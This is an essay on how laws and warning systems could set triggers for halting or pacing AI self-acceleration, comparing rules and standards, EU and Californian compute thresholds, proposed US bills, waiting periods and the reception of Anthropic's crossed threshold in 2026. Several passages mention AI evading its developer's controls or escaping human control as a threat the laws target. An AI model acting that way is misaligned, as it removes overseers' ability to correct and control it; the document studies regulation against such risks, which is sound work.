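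Before such an experiment, each side should state how likely it thinks each result is. Suppose those who expect an explosion give a 70% chance that ten times as many agents will at least double the progress made in a week, and the sceptics give 20%. If progress does at least double, the odds in favour of the first view should rise by a factor of 3.5, so someone who started at 50% should move to 78%. If it doesn't, that person should move to 27%. If both sides gave the same chance, the result would not help settle the dispute, and the regulator should pay for a different experiment.

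The trigger then needs regular reviews at which these results can change it. If the tasks AI can complete grow tenfold in a year, annual reviews are too infrequent and quarterly ones make more sense. At each review, the regulator would update the false alarm record, publish the current range of estimates for *r*, and check which of the promised readings had appeared. Experts whose own test had contradicted their view could explain why they still held it. If they did this repeatedly, the regulator could give their estimates less weight, much as Cooke's method does for experts who keep getting questions with known answers wrong.

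## Which kind of trigger holds up in law?

Quarterly reviews keep a trigger up to date, but a company can't plan around a law whose meaning might change at the next review. Lawyers have long debated how much a law should settle in advance. A *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, fixes most of what the law requires before anyone acts, while a *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves much of that for a court or an official to decide afterwards.

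### The cost of deciding in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of each. A rule costs more to write, because lawmakers have to study the problem first. A standard costs more to use, because people have to predict how an official would judge their case, and the official then has to judge it. Suppose a rule costs 1,000 units to write and 1 per use, while a standard costs 100 to write and 20 per use. The rule becomes cheaper overall at the 48th use. Kaplow also counts people's decisions about how to comply as uses, so a law can be in constant use even if hardly anyone goes to court.

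A government might order a halt only once in several years, which is too rare to justify much work on a detailed rule. But every company needs to know before each training run whether a law covers the model, and a simple numerical threshold makes that easy to check. A rule about AI may also go out of date before it has been used enough to justify the work of writing it. However, the exact requirements of a standard are settled only after someone has acted, which is too late if the damage is permanent.

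Rules and standards also go wrong in different ways. Suppose a company with weak security becomes dangerous once its rate of progress reaches 1.7 times its earlier rate, and a company with strong security only at 2.5 times. A rule that set the limit at 2 would wrongly let the first company continue at 1.9 and wrongly stop the second at 2.1. Officials who applied a standard against "unsafe" progress could judge both cases correctly. But neither company could be sure of the decision beforehand, so a cautious one might stop at 1.5 and a bold one might continue to 3. Kaplow points out that rules don't have to be simple. Lawmakers could set one limit for companies with strong security and another for the rest, if they knew enough to choose both.

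In these terms, a dashboard is a rule if it combines its indicators in a fixed way and a standard if officials interpret them at their discretion. A single threshold can also contain a standard. Anthropic's, for example, depends on whether a substantial role for AI is "plausible". Germany's emergency brake, which the Constitutional Court upheld, was close to a pure rule, since anyone could look up the case rate.

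### Compute thresholds in the EU and California

Existing AI laws rely heavily on training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The EU AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that the model will reach it. The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

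The number creates only a presumption. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has most of the evidence. The same approach could work for AI self-acceleration, with a rate of progress above 2 creating a presumption of danger. A company that keeps its best evidence from the public, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report, would then have a strong reason to show that evidence to the regulator.

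The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training
- the kinds of input and output
- test results, including the model's autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks
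- its reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The annex sets no weights for its criteria and no rule for combining them, so it is a dashboard that officials interpret using their own judgment. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months or challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. EU judges usually overturn complex technical assessments only for a manifest error, a procedural failure or inadequate reasons, so the Commission has considerable discretion.

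California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has a higher threshold and no equivalent power of designation. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The fullest duties, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes these risks as ones that could cause more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

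These definitions can exclude serious cases. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under the California and New York laws the harm must come from a "single incident", a condition that an earlier federal draft left out. Five related incidents with 20 deaths each would kill 100 people, but none would pass the 50-death threshold. A revenue test can miss a rich company that has nothing to sell yet. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, which a revenue test in a federal draft would have missed.

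A bigger problem with the compute thresholds is that they can miss models that advance the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models are not "frontier models" under California's definition. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, because one larger model is enough, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that the company's Mythos and Fable models used more. backslashN worries that international agreements to verify compute could miss dangerous models, which may soon need less compute than inspectors would be watching for.

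Self-acceleration makes this worse, because it works largely by reducing the compute a model needs. Using the example figures in Anthropic's policy, efficiency triples in a normal year, so matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would then take only 3.3 × 10²⁵. In a year of doubled progress, efficiency rises 27-fold and the requirement falls to 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold as well. A compute threshold could therefore stop covering models of a given ability just as AI began to improve itself quickly.

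Both laws allow for revision. The Commission can change the EU figure by a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law, although Parliament or the member states can object. The amendments to the Act it proposed in November 2025 did not change the figure. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

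### How MetLife escaped designation

American financial law has used a single threshold alongside a multi-indicator dashboard. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced stricter supervision. Critics thought this covered too many ordinary lenders, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide case by case whether to apply stricter rules to groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. A Federal Reserve review found that lighter rules and weaker supervision after the 2018 law had made it harder to supervise the bank effectively.

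Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, designate any other financial company, such as an insurer, whose distress could threaten the country's financial stability. Instead of a numerical threshold, the statute lists ten considerations, including leverage, size and links to other firms, plus any other risk factor the council finds appropriate. Designation takes a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary's.

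The council published guidance in 2012 on how it would use this power. It would look more closely at a company with at least $50 billion in assets that also met any one of five further tests, such as $20 billion of debt or assets worth 15 times its equity. That first stage was a fixed rule, but the later stages relied on judgement about how vulnerable the company was and how much damage its distress would do.

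In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, a large insurer, and MetLife sued. The statute allows a court to overturn a designation only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", which normally favours the agency. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer still struck down the designation. She found that the council had promised in its guidance to assess how likely MetLife was to get into trouble, but had assumed the trouble and studied only its effects, without admitting that it had changed its approach. The council had also not properly estimated the losses that other firms would suffer, and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, so no higher court ruled on these points.

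The council lost mainly because it had not done what it said it would do, and Collyer did not object to a decision based on many factors. An AI regulator could also break its word if it promised to examine whether AI had caused a company's acceleration and then ordered a halt because of the speed alone. Detailed guidance helps companies prepare, but each promise in it gives challengers another possible ground for a lawsuit. In 2019 the council added promises to assess the likelihood of distress and to weigh costs and benefits, but it dropped them from its 2023 guidance.

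The MetLife case took about fifteen months from designation to judgment. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about eighteenfold in that period. MetLife remained designated during the case, and an AI halt would likewise need to stay in force, because if a judge suspended it until the final ruling, a company could defeat it by prolonging the case.

### What would set off the new proposals

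None of the American proposals of late 2026 had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The other proposals in the table come from Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The last column gives the question a court would probably have to answer.

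| Proposal | What sets it off | Who decides | Whose data | Question for a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A finding that a model is dangerous | Commerce Department | Independent verifiers | Did the evidence support the finding? |
| MONITOR Act | A planned release of an advanced model | Commerce Department | Independent verifiers | Was it reasonable to refuse approval? |
| SAFE AI Act | Planned use or release, or growth beyond a set bound | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | Did the regulator justify the standard or bound? |
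| Anthropic's leaked draft | An imminent risk of mass harm | A court, at the government's request | Evaluators whom companies may pay | Is the harm imminent? |
| AI Futures Project's compute minimums | Too little compute for customers or open safety work | Government, using outside auditors | Company computing records | Was the share too low? |
| Amodei's waiting period | A much stronger model finishes training | The law, with an agency setting the length | Training and usage records | Did the company use the model too soon? |

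Only the SAFE AI Act refers directly to the pace of progress. The other two bills and Anthropic's draft address dangerous models, but a model can pass every test for cyberattacks and biological weapons and still greatly speed up research.

### Powers to block a model

Under the MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Release is easy to identify, but self-acceleration happens before it. A company could use a model for its own research for months without asking for approval. The SAFE AI Act avoids this gap because government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release.

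Approval also requires staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that an earlier plan for a pre-release check would work only as well as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could keep up with new models. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

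The FRONTIER Act has changed a lot since July. The original version let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, but it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. It has no binding federal safety standards, which keeps it flexible but gives companies little notice of what would get a model blocked. Courts would also have fewer criteria for reviewing a decision to block one.

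Anthropic's draft bill contains numbers, but it works as a standard. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

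Those figures do not set a bright line, because they describe harm that has not happened and that nobody can measure. The outcome would depend mostly on what "imminent" meant. The law would not apply to a company whose AI had doubled its rate of progress unless someone could connect that speed to a particular disaster in the near future. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the government would also have to prove its case to a court before it could block a model. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would leave the model available while the government gathered its proof. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under current law.

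Amodei (2026) went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that would let the government block internal training and use, as well as releases, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but still prefers them to leaving the decision with the companies. That seems right, though the MetLife case shows that an agency has to record how it reached its judgement.

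Liability could fill some gaps in any of these laws. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every regulation. This classic standard can cover conduct that rule-writers didn't foresee, but courts apply it after the harm. Both Amodei and Mowshowitz therefore want liability in addition to regulation.

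### Limits on growth, compute and risk

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, a power that Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Congress would not have to choose a number now, because CAISI could set one later and change it. Companies would still know the limit before they had to obey it.

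A bound on growth would need a definition of capability, and METR's estimates for a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. The regulator would have to choose a method in advance and explain the choice. American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, so a judge could decide that "growth in capabilities" means something other than what CAISI thought. Congress could reduce this risk by expressly giving CAISI the power to define the term. Bounds on inputs such as compute would be easier to check from records, but developers could get around them with better software.

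The main objection to the bill is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. METR's doubling time implies that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 32-fold in that period. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers almost at once. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes these as powers to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". That is a different standard, and a fast but so far harmless acceleration might not meet it.

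The AI Futures Project would start with simpler limits, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest four in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. A milder version would reserve perhaps 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. Few companies would publish their best ideas for making AI stronger, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety work.

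A court could review such a limit fairly easily, since the company either kept to the required share of its compute or did not. The objection is that the limit applies whether or not AI is speeding up its own development, and a 5% allowance would be very expensive in a safe year. Lifland and colleagues would adjust the shares as the government got better at measuring capabilities, which brings back the measurement problem in a milder form.

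Their third option is a limit on the age or ability of the models a company may use for research. The fourth is a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% existential risk a month. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system if officials ran it well, but they warn that it would be more open to incompetence and abuse because risk estimates are subjective. A limit of 1% a month would also allow about 11% a year. In court, one expert could put the risk at 0.5% and another at 5%, and a judge would have no good way to choose between them.

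Companies have discussed a voluntary limit based on pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company commit not to train a model below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures, but pretraining loss doesn't cover the later stages of training. In law, the loss would be easier to verify than the condition for moving past the limit, which would need its own test of whether a company understood its models.

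Other proposals would base the trigger on what AI does in the research process. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. A law could, for example, require extra safeguards once AI agents choose, run and judge experiments without a person's approval. Inspectors could check this using permissions and logs. But a company could have someone approve everything within seconds, so the law would also have to define meaningful approval.

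The Institute for Progress likewise wants thresholds for particular research activities that could cause severe harm. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and compute to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. This would be easier to defend in court than a halt because it would burden the company less, but the institute has not said where the thresholds should be.

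### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Amodei also proposes a speed limit that doesn't require measuring speed. After a company finished training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Because this bright-line rule is based on an event, the end of training, a company would know exactly when it could begin that work.

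A fixed wait would also restrict companies little when progress is slow and more when it is fast, without anyone having to settle disputes over baselines or causes. At METR's latest doubling time, a 60-day-old model can handle tasks about 68% as long as those the newest model can handle. If the doubling time fell to one month, the figure would be only about 25%.

Critics mostly object that the waiting period would not delay AI development enough. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both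 estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their broad agreement is little extra evidence. Amodei had earlier written about gaining an extra year or two.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this delay as an experiment. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day delay hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that perhaps six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much stricter age limit of perhaps nine months. At the current doubling time, companies would then do research with models that could handle tasks only about 18% as long as the newest ones could.

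Applying the wait would also take some judgement. Whether capabilities are "significantly greater" would be open to dispute, and a company could split one large improvement into ten small ones, none of them significant. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait covers every small improvement. An age limit on all models would close this gap, but the law would still need to define when training ends for a model that the company keeps updating. The law would also have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, which the wait would allow. Evaluators inside the company could check the usage records, and a court could settle most disputes by looking at who used the model, when and for what.

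The agency's power to lengthen the wait would be harder to review. Going from 60 days to 200 would cost a company a great deal, and if the change were left to the agency's "discretion", the company couldn't tell what might cause it. The agency could publish a dashboard and a schedule, such as 60 days normally, 120 if two signals fire and 200 if three do. A faulty reading would then change the length of a delay instead of imposing a halt. The agency would also be wise to state when it might depart from the schedule, as bank regulators do under guided discretion, since a court could hold it to whatever it had promised.

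## Which kind of warning leads people and governments to act?

A trigger that survives a legal challenge still achieves nothing if the people in charge ignore it. Some warning systems for wars, epidemics, terrorism and famine have used a single threshold and others several levels, and governments have ignored both kinds.

### A point on which people can agree

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better than 11:40, but each person expects the other to think of it. A choice that people converge on for this reason became known as a *focal point*.

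AI companies face a similar problem. Several might slow down if their rivals did too, but they would have to agree on when. A doubling of the rate of progress is easier to agree on than a factor of 1.8 or a composite score of 0.63. But the companies' policies have used different multiples and baselines, so no focal point exists yet.

Schelling also thought that differences of kind make better limits than differences of degree. In the Second World War, both sides could understand "no gas", while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. By that reasoning, a ban on AI training its successor without human approval would be a stronger focal point than any limit on the speed of AI development.

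A clear line also makes inaction visible. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, he threatened air strikes but did not carry them out, and critics have faulted him for this ever since. They would have had much less to criticize if he had promised only to watch a range of indicators. The line may also have done some good, since Syria agreed under the threat of strikes to give up its declared stockpile.

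### Known and unknown thresholds

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested in 2012 whether a known danger point helps people cooperate. They put students in groups of ten, and each player could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each to contribute and the other ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, every player lost €15.

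If everyone contributes 15 chips, each player pays €6, receives €7.50 and avoids the loss. A player who then holds back one chip saves less than €1 and loses €15, so nobody gains by contributing less.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Together with the €0.05 payment, an extra chip is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the player who pays €1 for it, so every player is tempted to let the others contribute.

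Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the disaster. When groups didn't know where it was, cooperation collapsed and disaster was almost certain. In a further version, the loss ranged from €10 to €20, and uncertainty about its size made little difference.

In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg published a second experiment that varied how uncertain the threshold was. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide, with a sharp change in between. The stakes of the first experiment show why:

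| Possible location of the threshold | Value of one more chip to the player who pays €1 for it |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150, with 149 already contributed | €15.05 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 |

Once the range is wider than about 16 chips, the last chips cost a player more than they return.

These results support single thresholds less than they seem to. In the game, the disaster actually happened at 150 chips. Nobody knows whether AI self-acceleration becomes dangerous at 1.5 times the old pace or at 10 times, and setting a policy threshold at 2 doesn't change that. Climate policy has the same problem. Governments agreed in 2010 to keep warming below 2°C, and global emissions kept rising for most of the next decade.

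However, a policy can make the penalty certain. If the organisers had fined every player €15 whenever the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, they would have recreated the game with a known threshold, regardless of where the real danger was. An AI threshold could work the same way, but only if companies expected the penalty to follow, and Anthropic's threshold carried almost no penalty.

### An emergency with no middle level

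In January 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) could declare a "public health emergency of international concern", but it had no lower level of alert. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and was divided over whether the new coronavirus called for a declaration. Several members thought it was too early for an all-or-nothing declaration, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. WHO declared the emergency a week later, when it knew of 98 cases outside China.

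Governments' slow response afterwards probably mattered more than the lost week. An independent panel that reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month because many countries waited to see what would happen. Many acted only after WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, although that word had no legal force under the health regulations. The word may have prompted them to act, but by then they had also seen Italy's hospitals fill up.

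Countries amended the regulations in June 2024. Negotiators had discussed an early alert below the emergency level, but they left it out and instead added a level above the emergency, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. A higher level would not have helped the committee members who hesitated in January 2020, because they wanted a way to give a milder warning.

### Five colours that rarely changed

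More warning levels don't help if the level in force stops changing. In 2002 the US government introduced a terrorism alert with five colours, from green to red. It never lowered the national level to either of the two lowest, green and blue. An official who lowered the level just before an attack would have taken the blame, but officials faced no penalty for leaving it at yellow. People also learned very little from the alert about what the threat was or what they should do about it.

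A review group reported in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst had lost confidence in it. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, wrote the same year that colleagues had pressed him to raise the threat level shortly before the 2004 election and that he had wondered whether their reasons were political.

In 2011 the government dropped the colour system, which had almost always been on. The new system had two kinds of alert, one for elevated threats and one for imminent threats. Each alert had to describe the threat as far as possible, and it expired on a stated date unless officials extended it. The bar for issuing an alert was so high that the government had issued none by December 2015, when it added a milder "bulletin" for more general threats.

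### Three measurements and one word

Famine classification combines several measurements with a single public line. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which UN agencies, aid groups and governments use, has five phases. It classifies an area as in famine when all of these are true:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished
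- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger, or from hunger and disease together

A famine declaration follows the strict "all signals must fire" rule, which rarely gives false alarms but misses many real cases. The public hears only the result, and "famine" is a word everyone understands. A declaration creates no legal duty to act, but it can bring in money. In Somalia, forecasters had warned of a crisis since 2010, but aid rose sharply only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. About 258,000 people died, roughly half of them before the declaration.

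In 2022 Somalia came close to famine again but never met all three conditions for declaring one. Researchers later estimated that the drought had caused about 43,000 extra deaths that year. A government or donor that waited for a famine declaration before acting would not have responded that year.

Missing data cause further delay, because deaths are hard to count in a war. In February 2024 Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that a child was dying every two hours in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan. The IPC's review committee did not confirm famine there until August. In December, a day before a new report was due to show famine spreading, Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC.

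The IPC can get around some of these gaps. If two of the three conditions are clearly met, analysts may infer the third from other evidence and classify a famine "with reasonable evidence", as they did for Gaza Governorate in August 2025. Israel rejected the finding and accused the IPC of bending its own standards. The classification made news around the world, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the ceasefire, which came seven weeks later and had many other causes.

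This design is attractive for AI because it lets experts weigh several readings while giving the public one clear result. The IPC's lower phases also give donors a reason to act before a famine, though the Somali cases show that those phases get much less attention.

### The reaction in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold is the only test so far of how people respond to a threshold for AI self-acceleration. The press noticed it before the company declared that it had been met. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a daily AI briefing, covered the filing of 2 November under a headline about the company crossing its own red line. It also repeated TechCrunch's caution that such a filing is both disclosure and marketing.

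METR's report three days later seems to have had a stronger effect. The Associated Press story, Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), led with METR's estimate and did not mention the threshold. It called the findings significant because most earlier information about the technology and its risks had come from AI companies. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026), Irwin, Hashim and Ford described some of the most visceral panic they had seen among AI safety researchers in some time, along with outrage at Anthropic's redactions.

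Much of this information was not new, since Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.5 or more in a system card about six weeks earlier. Yet Mowshowitz was struck by how many people METR's report surprised, including METR's own team. He cites one researcher who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. People reacted more strongly to METR's report partly because its number was higher, but they also seem to have believed an outside evaluator more readily than the company.

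Campaigners used both the report and the threshold. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, accused Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build itself. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites METR's figure and quotes the filing of 2 November, although Anthropic had declared the threshold met on 10 November. The institute was promoting a joint statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The joint statement accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and does not mention the threshold.

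Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to two Democratic colleagues on 19 November about the coming contest for majority leader. In the letter, he asks the party to consider banning recursive self-improvement and setting up a Senate committee on AI, but he does not mention the threshold or METR (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) describes demands for restrictions from leading Democrats, who were responding to Axios' reporting on safety alarms inside AI companies.

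States and the White House also acted. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report commissioned by California's governor that would let the state cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. In early December, Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

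Anthropic took its largest step on 30 November, when it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay.

### How much credit the threshold deserves

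Most of these demands came before the news about the threshold. Lawmakers were already calling for new rules in September, after an Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI might escape human control, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported the alarm in Congress the next day. Later that month, lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new federal department to police the industry (Maura Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). On 28 September, Brakel set out the Future of Life Institute's demand for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026).

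The midterm elections of 3 November are another likely cause. Irwin and colleagues called them a paradigm-shifting moment for AI policy, because Democrats had won heavily and voters had opposed unchecked data centre construction in 40 of 41 local ballots. Those results gave a senator good reason to write about AI two weeks later, regardless of what Anthropic had filed.

Anthropic's delay also fits an argument its chief executive was already making. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. The threshold may have influenced the decision to delay training, but the company's policy did not require a delay, and the stated reasons don't show that the threshold played a part.

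The threshold helped by giving reporters a story on 2 November, before METR had published anything, and by giving the Future of Life Institute a sentence from Anthropic's own filing to use against the company. It is probably also why Anthropic told investors something so specific.

These effects are real, but they are mostly on what people could say, and it is much harder to find a decision that the threshold caused. Hashim and colleagues trace the wave of fear to METR's report, with OpenAI's figures adding to it. Without METR, the same declaration would have come from a company about to sell shares, and many people would have dismissed it as advertising. METR's "twice as fast" would probably still have made the news if there had been no threshold. One episode with this many causes can't settle the question, but METR's independent measurement seems to have mattered more than the threshold.

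### When nothing visible happens

Anthropic crossed its line and the public saw no disaster. METR calls the line an early warning threshold, and an early warning is supposed to come before the harm, so the lack of a disaster doesn't make it a false alarm. But people who remember only that a company crossed a red line and no disaster followed may take the next crossing less seriously.

Some people were already sceptical in June, when Anthropic called for the option of a global slowdown (ABC7, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, 2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026). It came days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares, and the November declaration came shortly before the shares began trading. Sceptics have a fair reason to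 think a company doesn't believe its own warning if it announces danger and then carries on much as before.

Some evidence from tornadoes suggests that people heed warnings less after false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false alarm rate raised expected tornado deaths in the United States by 12% to 29%. However, Dow and Cutter found in 1998 that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether people in South Carolina evacuated before a hurricane. People may forgive a false alarm more easily when they can see on a weather map that the storm was real and turned away. AI self-acceleration is harder to see, so people may stop heeding warnings about it sooner.

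A regulator could reduce the damage by saying in advance what an alarm means. If it announced a crossed threshold by saying "we expect no harm from present models, but research may soon move faster than our safety checks", a month without harm would not discredit the alarm. The alarm could also expire after 90 days, as the later terrorism alerts did on their stated dates, unless the regulator published new evidence for renewing it. Some response should follow every alarm, even if it is only an inspection, so that people see that crossing the threshold has consequences.
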